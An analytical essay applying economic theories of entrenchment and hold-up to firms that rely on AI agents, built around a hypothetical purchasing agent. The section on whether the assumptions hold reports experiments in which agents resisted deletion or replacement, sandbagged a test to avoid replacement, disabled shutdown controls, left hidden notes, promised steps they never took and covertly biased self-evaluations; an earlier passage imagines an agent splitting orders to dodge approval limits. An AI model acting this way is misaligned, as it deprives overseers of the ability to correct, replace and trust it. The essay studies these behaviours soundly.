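# Entrenchment of AI agents through organization-specific knowledge and investments

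## What does it mean for an AI agent to be entrenched?

An agent is entrenched when replacing it would cost so much that its employer keeps it, even though a better or more obedient alternative is available. Economists developed the idea to describe company executives, and a related branch of economics covers customers who stay with a supplier because leaving is expensive. The same problem can arise with AI agents, because an agent that has done a job for months builds up records, scripts and access rights that a replacement would start without.

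Most of the vocabulary comes from the economics of delegation. In Eisenhardt's 1989 definition, quoted in the reference work *Agency Theory*, one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent), who performs it. American agency law also requires that both sides consent and that the agent act under the principal's control, according to the standard statement cited in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026). Whether software can consent is debatable, but the economic definition requires only delegation.

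An AI agent here is an AI model set up to carry out tasks over many steps with tools, records and permissions. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs a person's input. The incumbent is the manager, supplier or AI agent now doing a job, and the successor is whoever or whatever would take over. The replacement cost, written R, is everything the principal loses or pays in moving from the incumbent to the successor.

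A principal should care about R partly because the other means of control may be weak. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on AI agents that operate at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the training of an AI system to an incomplete contract, because the designer cannot specify every case and so cannot be sure what the system is optimizing. A principal in that position can still replace the agent, provided that replacement is affordable.

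Carlier and Davidson point out in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* that AI systems, unlike human workers, are easy to copy. Competition between copies could limit what any one agent extracts from its principal. They quote an economic argument in which the principal holds an auction among "otherwise identical" agents and picks the one that is cheapest to keep honest. That argument assumes the agents differ in no other way, but an agent with two years on the job differs in experience from a rival with none, even if both run on the same model.

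### The replacement rule

In a hypothetical example, a mid-sized pump maker handed its purchasing to an AI agent two years ago. The agent orders parts from about 400 suppliers, checks their invoices and chases late deliveries. It can commit up to $50,000 on an order without a person's approval. It has written several thousand notes recording details such as which supplier ships late in December and which gives a discount to customers who ask before the quarter ends. It has also written about sixty scripts that convert suppliers' price lists into the firm's own format. Two of the three human buyers who used to do this work have left.

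Now a rival product comes on the market. Once it is running properly, it would save the firm $0.5 million a year more than the incumbent does. The firm puts R at $2 million:

- $0.3 million to rebuild the connections to its accounting and warehouse systems
- $0.5 million to run both agents side by side for some months
- $1.2 million in late parts, missed discounts and wrong orders while the successor finds its feet

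The firm gains by switching only if the successor's advantage, added up over the period that matters, exceeds R. With an annual advantage *d* and a period of *T* years, the condition is

*d* × *T* > *R*

Switching breaks even after four years. Over three years, the successor is worth $1.5 million more than the incumbent, which is less than the $2 million cost of switching, so the firm does better to keep the worse agent. Over five years, the successor is worth $2.5 million more, so the firm should switch.

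Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. If the firm discounts future savings at 10% a year, five years of $0.5 million are worth only about $1.9 million today, and the firm should keep the incumbent. Choosing *T* is even harder when products improve every few months. A firm that expects an even better product in two years cannot count on five years of benefit from today's successor.

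The rule also implies that the incumbent can fall short of the successor by up to R in total without being replaced. That is about $667,000 a year over three years, or $400,000 a year over five. The shortfall could come from poor purchasing, a higher fee from the company that supplies the agent, or disobedience, such as splitting a $90,000 order in two to stay under the approval limit. The firm would keep even a disobedient agent as long as it valued the harm at less than the cost of switching.

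Given R, keeping the incumbent is the right decision over three years. If the firm made a mistake, it did so earlier, while R was growing to $2 million and nobody was looking at it.

The best-developed estimates of R in practice concern chief executives. Remesal (2018), in *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?*, defines replacement cost much as above, as the present value of all explicit and implicit losses to investors. He estimates it at 3.4% of a firm's assets, or $64 million for the median American public company in his sample. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, found that the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Both economists modeled how boards decide and inferred the cost that would explain why boards dismiss so few chief executives. The gap between their estimates gives some idea of how much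 the results depend on the model and the data.

Taylor also concluded that most of his figure reflects the board's own reluctance rather than a real cost to shareholders. Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, gives plausible reasons for this reluctance: directors may be friends with the chief executive, and a dismissal reflects badly on the people who made the appointment. Taylor and Lyman use "entrenchment" only for the extra protection this reluctance gives. The usage here is broader and covers any case in which replacement cost shields an incumbent that the principal would otherwise replace. Their distinction still applies to AI agents. Friendship is not a factor, but the purchasing director who chose the agent and promised savings has a personal reason to put off admitting that something else is better. That reluctance is in addition to R.

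### The parts of a deployed agent

An AI agent has several parts, though people talk about replacing "the AI" as if it were one object. Anthropic divides an agent into four: the model, the harness (instructions and guardrails), the tools, and the environment in which it runs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) uses "harness" for nearly everything around the model and breaks it into eight components, including memory, tools and permissions. Its definition excludes the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's behaviour, and whatever the agent is working on. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also separates the harness from the environment. The wider meaning of "harness" is more useful for analysing replacement because it covers most of what a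 firm would have to rebuild. The table lists the model, the harness's core, and four other parts that affect R.

| Part | What it does | In the purchasing agent | What a successor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the reasoning and the text | A large language model rented from a provider | Nothing, if it brings its own model |
| Harness core | Calls the model in a loop and supplies standing instructions | Rules for comparing quotes and for when to stop and ask | Instructions that suit the new model |
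| Memory | Keeps information from one session to the next | Notes on 400 suppliers | The notes, in a form it can use |
| Tools | Let the model act | Email, the order form, sixty scripts | The same tools, or substitutes |
| Integrations | Connect the tools to the firm's systems | Links to accounting and the warehouse | New or adapted connections |
| Permissions | Set what the agent may do unasked | Orders up to $50,000 | A fresh decision about trust |

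Agent state means everything in these rows that has accumulated through use: notes, scripts, adjusted settings and, in some systems, changes to the weights.

Evidence from programming tasks suggests that much of an agent's usefulness comes from outside the model. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on a 50-task benchmark in one harness and 12% in another. Those scores represent one task and six tasks, so the sixfold ratio deserves little weight. A better-controlled comparison on 169 tasks kept the model fixed and changed several harness settings together, and the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, goes as far as describing a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness rather than a model with accessories.

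This helps a firm that controls its own harness, since it can change the model and keep much of what made the agent useful. But the model and the harness are not fully independent. Gertler and colleagues note that developers train models with particular harnesses, so a new model may work poorly with the old harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) adds that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve. The pump maker might put a stronger model behind its old instructions and get little benefit, because the instructions still work around weaknesses that the new model lacks.

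Agents also write some of this material themselves. Gertler and colleagues observe that leading coding agents now generate parts of their own harness. A successor will then have to use things the incumbent wrote.

### Provider, model version or deployment

A firm that feels stuck with its AI agent may be stuck with any of three things, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The pump maker may be stuck with a provider, the company that sells access to the model, which is the ordinary supplier problem. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces switching costs to any investment specific to the current seller that the buyer must duplicate for a new one. For the pump maker, these investments would include the security review, the staff training and the connections built to one company's interface. As a result, according to Farrell and Klemperer in *Coordination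 and Lock-In*, customers do not move when another supplier becomes more efficient. The remedies are common standards and contracts that keep a second provider available.

The firm may also be stuck with a model version. Its provider offers a newer model on the same terms, but the firm stays with the old one because two years of instructions and checks fit the old model's quirks. To switch, the firm has to test the new version on its own purchasing tasks and rework the harness where results get worse. Having a second provider doesn't help with this.

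Finally, the firm may depend on one deployment, meaning a particular installation and the state it has accumulated. Another pump maker that installed the identical product last week could drop it tomorrow and lose almost nothing, because it has not yet built up the notes, scripts, settings and trust that the first firm has. The remedy is for the firm to hold that state itself, in a form that another agent can use, and to test periodically that another agent can use it.

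Software companies have noticed the commercial value of this last kind of dependence. According to Activant Capital's *The Last AI Switching Cost?* (2026), AI companies have mostly told investors since 2023 that their accumulated record of how each customer works protects their business. Activant, itself an investor, argued in April that control of such context would be decisive, but withdrew that part of its claim by August. How strongly such records discourage customers from switching is therefore an open question.

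Some of that state began as human knowledge. In *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming*, Crimmins argues that agents come to record how the people around them sequence questions and handle ambiguous rules, and that these records stay behind when the people leave. He worries about the workers, who must start again elsewhere. For the pump maker, though, the consequence is that with two of its three buyers gone, the agent's notes may be the only remaining account of how those two dealt with a difficult supplier.

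### Entrenched, or just good at the job?

An incumbent that outperforms every available alternative on its merits is not entrenched, because the principal has no wish to replace it. However, skill and accumulated advantage look alike from outside, since both produce better results than a newcomer's.

The test for entrenchment is whether the incumbent would keep its advantage if the successor had the same records and tools. Suppose the pump maker tries the rival product for a month without the notes and scripts, and it does $40,000 worse than the incumbent. The firm then hands over the notes and scripts, repeats the trial, and the rival does $40,000 better. The incumbent's lead came entirely from the notes and scripts it had accumulated. If the incumbent had stayed ahead in the second trial, the firm would have had some reason to think it was the better agent.

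If an AI agent still outperforms a replacement that has been given its notes, that is only some evidence that it is more capable, because the notes may be useless to anyone else. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989), which set out the theory of managers who invest in being hard to replace, mentions a secretary who keeps files in a way that others would find very hard to figure out. A successor given those files would still do worse, and the secretary would look more talented than she is. An agent's notes could fail in the same way if they used private abbreviations or referred to scripts that nobody documented. A useful cross-check is to compare the two agents on work where neither has any history, such as purchasing for a newly acquired subsidiary, so that old notes can't explain a difference in performance.

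Skill and entrenchment can also grow together. Shleifer and Vishny concede that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for shareholders, even though they also make the manager harder to remove. The agent's notes on 400 suppliers likewise save the firm money every week, but they also account for a good part of the $1.2 million it would lose during a changeover. Telling the agent to stop taking notes would lower R but make the purchasing worse.

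Company executives can also have formal protections, such as staggered boards, where only some directors come up for election each year, or poison pills, which make a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive. Lyman counts these as entrenchment. Shleifer and Vishny treat them separately because they are not tied to one manager's abilities and the board understands and endorses them. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a three-year contract with a termination fee. The fee adds to R like any other cost, but the pump maker can read the amount before it signs and bargain over it, whereas nobody told it in advance how much the supplier notes would add.

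## Why would a manager invest in being hard to replace?

A manager who is hard to replace can bargain for more money and more freedom. Shleifer and Vishny explain how managers reach that position by spending their employer's money on manager-specific investments, which are assets worth more under the incumbent than under any available successor. The secretary with the baffling filing system does this on a small scale, since she builds the system during paid hours. A plant manager can get the same protection by always having a project under way that nobody else could finish.

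Shleifer and Vishny's main example is a railroad with more cash than it needs. Its chief executive is the best person available to run a railroad, and can either upgrade the line or pay the cash out as dividends. They expect the executive to choose the upgrade even if dividends are the better use of the money, because shareholders lose more if the executive leaves when more of their wealth is in the railroad. The executive may also enjoy running railroads, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

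Earlier work on specialized assets predicted that people would invest too little because the other side could exploit them once they had invested. Managers, however, invest too much because they are spending the shareholders' money.

### The model step by step

An incumbent has ability *a* at running some line of business, and the best available successor has a lower ability *s*. The incumbent invests an amount *I* at a cost of *p* per unit. This produces profits of *B*(*I*) per unit of ability, with each extra unit of investment adding less than the one before. Before the manager's pay, the firm under the incumbent is worth

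*a* × *B*(*I*) − *p* × *I*

A successor would inherit *I* and could add a further amount *J*, which would make the firm worth

*s* × *B*(*I* + *J*) − *p* × (*I* + *J*)

The model assumes that the investment is irreversible and has no resale value, so *J* cannot be negative. Shleifer and Vishny say they assume this only for simplicity, and that a resale price below cost would also work. By the same logic, hiring extra staff does little to protect a manager, since a successor can dismiss them, but building a specialized plant that would sell only at a heavy loss protects the manager a lot.

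The successor is less able in this business and would have preferred a smaller investment, so *J* is zero. The cost *p* × *I* is then the same whoever is in charge, and the profit gap between the two managers is

(*a* − *s*) × *B*(*I*)

As long as *a* is greater than *s*, the gap widens with every unit invested.

The manager and the board negotiate pay only after the manager has invested the money. Pay is an increasing function *f* of the gap, and it includes perks and pet projects that the board knowingly tolerates. The cost of the investment doesn't affect pay, because the board can't get that money back and wants the best manager for the assets it now has.

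Whether the manager keeps the job also depends on the board's leniency, *C*. The board dismisses the incumbent only if the successor would earn more than *C* in extra profit, so a lenient board will keep a manager who is worse than the alternative. Shleifer and Vishny think that *C* is very high at many firms. The gap is a loss that shareholders would suffer if the manager were replaced, whereas *C* is a shortfall that the board tolerates for its own reasons, much like the reluctance to fire chief executives that Taylor estimated.

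The board must also allow the investment. It may do so because it knows too little to judge the project, or because it likes the manager's general strategy. Even several years later, it can be very hard to tell whether a manager overpaid by 10% for a company with long-lived, growing income, but it may be much easier to see that the firm now depends on the manager.

If the manager owns a fraction *θ* of the shares, her wealth is her pay plus *θ* times whatever the firm is worth after her pay. She increases *I* until one more unit no longer makes her richer:

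*θ* × [*a* × *B*′(*I*) − *p*] + (1 − *θ*) × *f*′ × (*a* − *s*) × *B*′(*I*) = 0

*B*′ is the extra profit per unit of ability from one more unit of investment, and *f*′ is the manager's share of one more dollar of gap. The first term is the effect on the value of her shares, which is zero at the investment that maximizes the firm's value and negative beyond it. The second term is the effect on her pay, which is always positive. She therefore invests past the value-maximizing level, until the loss on her shares from one more unit cancels the gain in pay.

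### A worked example

Suppose that *B*(*I*) = 2√*I*, each unit of investment costs 1, the incumbent's ability is 10 and the successor's is 8. The manager owns 20% of the firm and receives half the gap as pay. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

The firm's value before pay is 20√*I* − *I*, which peaks at an investment of 100. The manager's own wealth is 5.6√*I* − 0.2*I*, which peaks at 196.

| | Best for the firm | Manager's choice |
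|---|---|---|
| Investment | 100 | 196 |
| Firm value before pay | 100 | 84 |
| Profit gap over the successor | 40 | 56 |
| Manager's pay | 20 | 28 |
| Firm value after pay | 80 | 56 |
| Manager's wealth (pay plus 20% of value after pay) | 36 | 39.2 |

Overinvestment lowers the firm's value after the manager's pay by 24. Of this, 16 is lost value and 8 is a transfer to the manager. Shleifer and Vishny point out that such a transfer can hurt shareholders even when the investment is good. A board may therefore have reason to refuse a project that would raise the firm's value but give the manager too much bargaining power.

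The decision destroys 16 of value, but the manager gains 3.2 because the other shareholders bear most of the waste. Executive pay is therefore a poor guide to the damage. It may be small relative to the value of the firm, but the investments managers make to protect or raise their pay can be very expensive.

In the equation, only the manager's shares limit how much she invests. With a 50% stake, she would invest 121 and the firm's value would fall only to 99. With a 10% stake, she would invest 361, leaving a firm worth 19 that owes her 38 in pay. Shleifer and Vishny recognize that in practice the board or a hostile bidder would step in at some point.

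Irreversibility matters just as much. If the firm could resell its assets at full cost, each manager could adjust it to the size that suited them, 100 for the incumbent and 64 for the successor. The gap would then be 36 no matter how much the incumbent had bought, so she would gain nothing by overinvesting.

### Informal promises

A manager can make herself hard to replace through the firm's agreements, as well as through its plants and track. A written agreement with a supplier or an employee stays with the firm when the manager leaves, but an informal one often rests on her own reputation and may end when she goes. Shleifer and Vishny therefore expect managers to leave more of the firm's agreements informal than shareholders would like. For example, a valued employee who accepts low pay now because her boss has promised a promotion may quit when the boss does. Shleifer and Vishny also cite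 Steve Ross, the chief executive of Warner and one of the highest paid in the United States. His friend Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if Ross left.

This may explain why, as Johnson and colleagues found, a company's share price can jump when an executive dies suddenly. The jump is puzzling because the board could have fired an executive who was so bad for shareholders. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that a fired executive can take customers and staff elsewhere, whereas if he dies, the firm probably keeps many of these relationships and no longer has to pay his high wage. But the price would also jump if a lenient board had simply kept a poor executive for too long, so the finding doesn't show which explanation is right.

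### Does the evidence support the theory?

Shleifer and Vishny did not test their model on new data. They cite studies showing that managers often make investments that reduce shareholders' wealth:

- Roll's 1986 review of merger research found that bidders often lose market value when they announce a bid.
- Lang, Stulz and Walkling found such losses at bidders whose market value was low relative to their assets.
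- McConnell and Muscarella found spending on oil exploration that reduced shareholders' wealth.
- Lewellen, Loderer and Rosenfeld found acquisitions that did the same, especially where managers owned few shares.

The last finding fits the model well, since a small stake is what lets the manager overinvest. But managers with small stakes would also waste more money if they simply enjoyed running large companies. On this rival view, managers do more or less whatever they like, and being hard to replace has nothing to do with it. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that a chief executive has such freedom just by holding the job. They admit, though, that the rival view would be extremely difficult to reject, because it amounts to claiming that managers like whatever they are seen to do.

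The theory also predicts, more distinctively, that managers whose jobs are at risk will choose investments that require their own skills. When a firm loses its technological lead, for example, it needs someone who can cut costs, and a chief executive with a background in marketing becomes easier to replace. That executive would then buy a company with established brands, where marketing skill would matter again. The losses at weak bidders are consistent with this prediction, but they don't show why the executives made the acquisitions. The evidence that managers invest wastefully is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they do so to entrench themselves.

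### Managers who leave a legacy

The incumbent in this model is better than the successor at running the assets. *Managerial Legacies, Entrenchment and Strategic Inertia* (Casamatta and Guembel, 2007) shows that a manager can become entrenched without this advantage. In that paper's model, a chief executive chooses a strategy that affects results over two periods. Able executives choose good strategies and the rest choose bad ones, but nobody can directly observe whether a strategy is good. After a poor first period, the board can keep the executive or hire someone who would carry out the same strategy equally well.

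The newcomer costs the firm more. If the strategy succeeds, the incumbent gets the credit for having chosen it, and that prospect motivates him to work hard for less money. The newcomer inherited the strategy, so its success does nothing for her reputation and the firm has to motivate her entirely with cash.

For example, suppose the effort of working hard costs either manager the equivalent of $100,000. Hard work raises the chance of success from 40% to 90% if the strategy is sound and has no effect otherwise, and the strategy has a 50% chance of being sound. Hard work then raises the newcomer's chance of earning a bonus by 25 percentage points, so she needs a bonus of $400,000. If vindication is worth $100,000 to the incumbent, he needs only $300,000. The board therefore keeps him, and because he foresees this, the threat of dismissal does little to motivate him in the first period.

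If a firm changes strategy, the incumbent manager has a reason to let the new strategy fail, because its success would prove that his original choice was wrong. The firm therefore needs a new manager to carry it out. Since new managers are expensive, the firm will sometimes keep a strategy it believes is probably wrong.

Casamatta and Guembel apply this to DaimlerChrysler. Jürgen Schrempp, who merged Daimler and Chrysler in 1998, stayed in charge through years of poor results, and the board abandoned his worldwide strategy at about the time it replaced him with Dieter Zetsche. They concede that the board probably chose Zetsche partly for his record of cutting costs. They also cite studies of several industries which found that a change of chief executive made a change of strategy more likely, while poor results alone did not. They knew of no study that had tested their predictions about dismissal,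 pay and strategy together.

The wage argument does not apply to AI agents, because nobody has to pay them a bonus for effort, but credit and blame are still hard to assign. If the pump maker brings in a successor and the next quarter goes badly, the cause might be the successor or supplier arrangements that the incumbent made a year earlier.

### Do the assumptions hold for AI agents?

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a manager invests in being hard to replace to get higher pay, but an AI agent draws no salary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no interests of its own, so incentive pay cannot influence it. The agent's decisions can still differ from what the principal wants.

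For AI agents, the closest substitutes for pay are resources, freedom to act and continued operation. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes allocating computing power, memory, permissions and tenure to agents according to their verified results, without claiming that agents want any of these things. In 240 runs with two models, wording about incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, but changing what the agents received raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%. This shows that resources help agents do their work, but not that agents will work to obtain them.

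Training might also give an agent something that functions like pay. The agent modeled in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) values the firm's profit plus a score from an unauthorized task. If such a score rose with the agent's lead over its alternatives, it would play the same role as *f*.

In experiments, some agents have acted as if they had a stake in staying. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated person give agents decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept deletion or hand their work to a replacement. Across 15 models, agents resisted the outcome their principal needed in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Resistance was most common, at 69%, when agents had to give up access or computing power. In one scenario, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of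 episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when it would not.

Self-protection does not explain all of the resistance. In 37% of cases, agents justified resisting by what would happen to them, but in 30% they pointed to the task and in 19% to other people. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. A conscientious human employee might also have hesitated to delete them. Zhang and colleagues also counted it as resistance when an agent handed a delegated decision back to the person, which they concede can be reasonable.

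Their main scenarios deliberately combined several pressures towards resistance. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used more ordinary tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. Some shortcuts involved disabling shutdown controls or taking another team's budget. Agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 2% to 18%, while telling agents that success was critical made no difference. These results suggest that most of these agents were trying to finish the job rather than protect themselves.

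Neither experiment tests the entrenchment model's central claim, which is about what a manager builds before anyone proposes a replacement. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues came closest with a task, one of seven, in which an agent could leave hidden notes for its own future sessions instead of using the approved handover. That task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 violations.

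A manager can entrench herself only if she influences what the firm invests in. Some AI agents now have a great deal of influence over what a firm builds. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI for which the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote all the code, tests, internal tools and documentation. The repository reached about a million lines in five months. Human review of changes was optional, and the agent sometimes wrote its own versions of functions available in public software libraries.

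Agents still rarely maintain the code they write. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made almost nine in ten of the later changes to code written by agents in the projects it examined. People who maintain the code can notice and undo arrangements that only the agent understands.

**Assets that favour the incumbent.** The model requires *a* to be greater than *s*, meaning that the agent's work must be worth more under that agent than under a successor. Lopopolo writes that the OpenAI repository is "optimized first for Codex's legibility", which sounds like a manager-specific investment. But he adds that its documentation also helps other agents working on the code, and to that extent it does not favour Codex.

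Research on code quality does not settle the question either. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, 2026) found that agents' completion rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on those of human developers. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) also found that agents usually did worse when building on agents' code. Code that is harder for everyone to use costs the firm money, but it protects the incumbent only if a successor has more trouble with it than the incumbent does. Testing that would require giving the same code to the agent that wrote it and to a different one.

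**Irreversibility.** The pump maker cannot recover what it spent on its agent's sixty scripts, but a successor might be able to rewrite them in an afternoon, in which case they offer little protection. The departure of two of the three human buyers is much harder to reverse, because a successor cannot easily bring them back. In the model, staff hired by the incumbent don't protect her, because a successor can dismiss them.

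The assumption that the overseer is poorly informed probably fits best. Few managers would read several thousand supplier notes, and asking the agent about them may not help much. In the cases of resistance that Zhang and colleagues recorded, agents' statements matched their actions only 43% of the time. In 35% of cases, the agent promised to take the required step and never did. Among resisting agents that had been asked to evaluate themselves or advise on whether they should stay, 65% acted covertly, for example by submitting a biased recommendation. The pump maker should therefore not rely on its incumbent agent to assess the rival product.

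### If the agent has no stake in staying

If the agent gains nothing from being hard to replace, *f*′ is zero and the second term of the equation disappears. In the worked example, an agent that otherwise served the firm well would invest 100 rather than 196. We would have no reason to expect it to favour assets that only it could use, or to keep agreements informal so that they would end when it left.

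However, the profit gap would still be 40 at an investment of 100, so the firm would lose 40 by switching to the successor, even though the investment was right for the firm and nobody made it to protect the incumbent. An inattentive overseer could still tolerate poor performance. The transfer would also remain if someone else could collect it, such as the provider that sets the agent's fee. These results require only specific assets and a principal that fails to count the cost of depending on them.

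The pump maker also can't tell whether an agent has a stake in staying from the reasons it gives. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. The models argued against replacement by pointing to accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. When the researchers removed the model's personal stake from one of the training responses, the response still recommended keeping the model for the same operational reasons. Those reasons may well be true, so the pump maker has to check how much of the work a successor could do.

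If an AI agent does gain from the gap, nothing in the model restrains its investment, because the only restraint in the equation was the manager's shares and an agent owns none. With *θ* at zero, the incumbent in the worked example would never stop investing, so the firm would have to impose any limit.

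## What is hold-up, and who could hold up a firm that relies on AI agents?

Shleifer and Vishny's manager becomes costly to replace by spending the firm's money. A firm can also make itself dependent by investing in something that pays off only with one partner. The partner can then demand better terms, because the firm cannot use the investment with anyone else. Economists call this hold-up. The pump maker could face it from the company that supplies its purchasing agent, and perhaps from the agent itself.

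*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates hold-up with a printing press. The owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment almost to $3,500 without losing the press. The $2,000 difference is a quasi-rent, the part of an asset's earnings that the owner would lose by moving it to its next best use or user. Without the second publisher, the owner could lose almost $3,000 a day. Moving the press elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day after running costs, so the owner would accept anything above $2,500.

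The press owner can also exploit the publisher by threatening to withdraw the press. Doing so would break the contract, but a newspaper with an edition due tonight can't wait for a court to enforce it. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't, since a book can wait and any printer in the country can print it. A firm that needs its purchasing agent every morning is more like the newspaper, because it can't wait for a court either.

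Competition among suppliers at the start doesn't prevent hold-up. The pump maker may have had ten bidders for its purchasing work and still be dealing with only one two years later. In a 1976 passage quoted in *The holdup game* (2020), Goldberg observed that a firm has several possible suppliers before it chooses a site for its plants, but the chosen supplier is then "isolated to some degree from competition". Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, attributes this change to asset specificity, the degree to which an asset loses value outside one particular relationship. A simple market contract usually works well for generic assets, but specific assets make the buyer and the supplier depend on each other.

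### Why fear of hold-up leads to too little investment

Suppose the pump maker is thinking of spending $100,000 to connect its warehouse system to one provider's agent. The connection would save $120,000 over its life with that provider but only $30,000 with any other. It is worth building because it would produce a net gain of $20,000 with that provider.

Once the firm has built it, however, leaving the provider would cost $90,000 in lost savings, so the provider can raise its fees by nearly that much before the firm leaves. Theoretical models often assume that the two sides split such an amount equally, according to Klein (2009) in *Asset specificity and holdups*. The firm would then keep only $75,000 in savings for the $100,000 it spent. A firm that expects this won't build the connection, and neither side will get the $20,000 gain.

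More often, a firm would still invest, but less than it should. In the earlier example of the manager, an investment of *I* produced a benefit of 20√*I*, and the best amount to invest was 100. Suppose now that a firm is investing its own money, that 30% of the benefit would survive a change of provider, and that the provider captures half of the rest. The firm keeps 65% of the benefit but pays the whole cost, so its gain is

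0.65 × 20√*I* − *I*

This is greatest at an investment of about 42. The manager chose 196 because most of the money belonged to the shareholders, whereas this firm pays for every unit itself and shares the benefit.

Both errors could occur in the same firm. The pump maker might hesitate to pay for a deeper connection to its warehouse while its agent keeps writing supplier notes that nobody has budgeted for. Fear of hold-up also leads firms to spend money to protect themselves. Klein and colleagues mention standby facilities and larger inventories, which for the pump maker might mean paying for a second agent it rarely uses or keeping an extra month of parts.

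### Who decides what the contract leaves out?

A contract can fix the agent's fee for several years, but it cannot cover every situation. According to Klein, hold-up can happen without deceit whenever conditions change in a way the contract doesn't cover and one side would gain more from exploiting the gap than it would lose in reputation.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as the right to make the decisions that a contract leaves open. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a further print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't cover further runs, the owner of the press decides. Grossman and Hart expect the run to go ahead whoever owns the press, since both sides can gain from it. But a printer who owns the press can refuse the run, and so will get more of the profit.

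The expected split affects what each side invests beforehand. A publisher that owned the press would have more reason to promote the book, while the printer, now an employee, might have less reason to improve the printing. One firm should therefore buy another only if gaining control improves its own management's work more than losing control harms the other's. Hart adds in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that dividing control between several owners is sometimes more efficient. He has since largely moved away from this theory, a change VoxEU attributes to an objection by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Even so, the theory raises a practical question for any buyer, which is who decides matters the contract does not cover.

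Grossman and Hart apply the theory to insurance sales. An independent insurance agent owns the list of clients, but an agent employed by the insurer does not, so only the independent agent can take the clients to another insurer. The pump maker's supplier notes are much like a client list. If they sit on the provider's servers and the contract doesn't mention exporting them, the provider can decide whether the firm may take them and at what price.

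### Can a firm own an AI agent's skill?

Buying the assets does not solve the hold-up problem when the valuable asset is a person's skill. Hart and Moore (1991), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, consider an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money but "cannot commit not to withdraw his human capital". Because he might quit, there is a limit to how much he can promise to repay. Similarly, an employer can own the office and the client list but cannot stop an employee from leaving with what she knows.

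Unlike an employee's skill, an AI model's skill is stored in weights that someone can own and copy. The provider usually owns the weights, and the firm rents access. The agent cannot resign, but the provider can withdraw it, so a firm that rents is no more secure than one that relies on employees. It may be less secure, because a provider that withdraws a model takes its skill from every customer at once, while an employee who leaves takes only one person's skill.

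Some developers release their models' weights, and Hadfield and Koh note that users can download these open-weight models in full and modify them. A firm that does this has a security that no employer of people has, because nobody can take the model away or raise the price of using it. But the firm has to run and maintain the model itself, and it may have to accept a less capable one. An agent that can't leave could also still do a job badly, and the firm might not be able to tell.

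### The dispute over General Motors and Fisher Body

For decades, the standard example of hold-up was Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors (GM). In 1919, GM agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. It also bought 60% of Fisher's shares. The commitment protected Fisher's investment in new capacity, and the price formula was supposed to protect GM. According to Klein and colleagues, demand then rose sharply, GM came to believe the price was too high, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to GM's assembly plants. GM found the relationship intolerable and bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

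Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, found "no evidence that a holdup occurred". Between 1922 and 1925, Fisher built body plants near GM's plants in Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint, Lansing and several other places. Fred Fisher, the eldest of the brothers who ran the company, joined GM's board in 1921, and two more brothers joined in 1924. Coase thought it ludicrous that GM would have kept promoting men who were exploiting it. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, describe a relationship of trust between the companies and deny that Fisher's production technology was specific to GM. They argue that GM bought Fisher for better coordination, a secure supply of bodies and the brothers' talents as executives.

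Klein now accepts that Fisher's new plants of 1922–24 were next to GM's and that GM owned the specialized tools and dies, but he still maintains that Fisher held up GM. In his revised account, Fisher resisted building the plants in 1922 until GM agreed to put up half the additional capital. The pricing formula had been designed to give Fisher a normal return on its own capital. It did not change when GM contributed, so Fisher earned more on every dollar it had invested.

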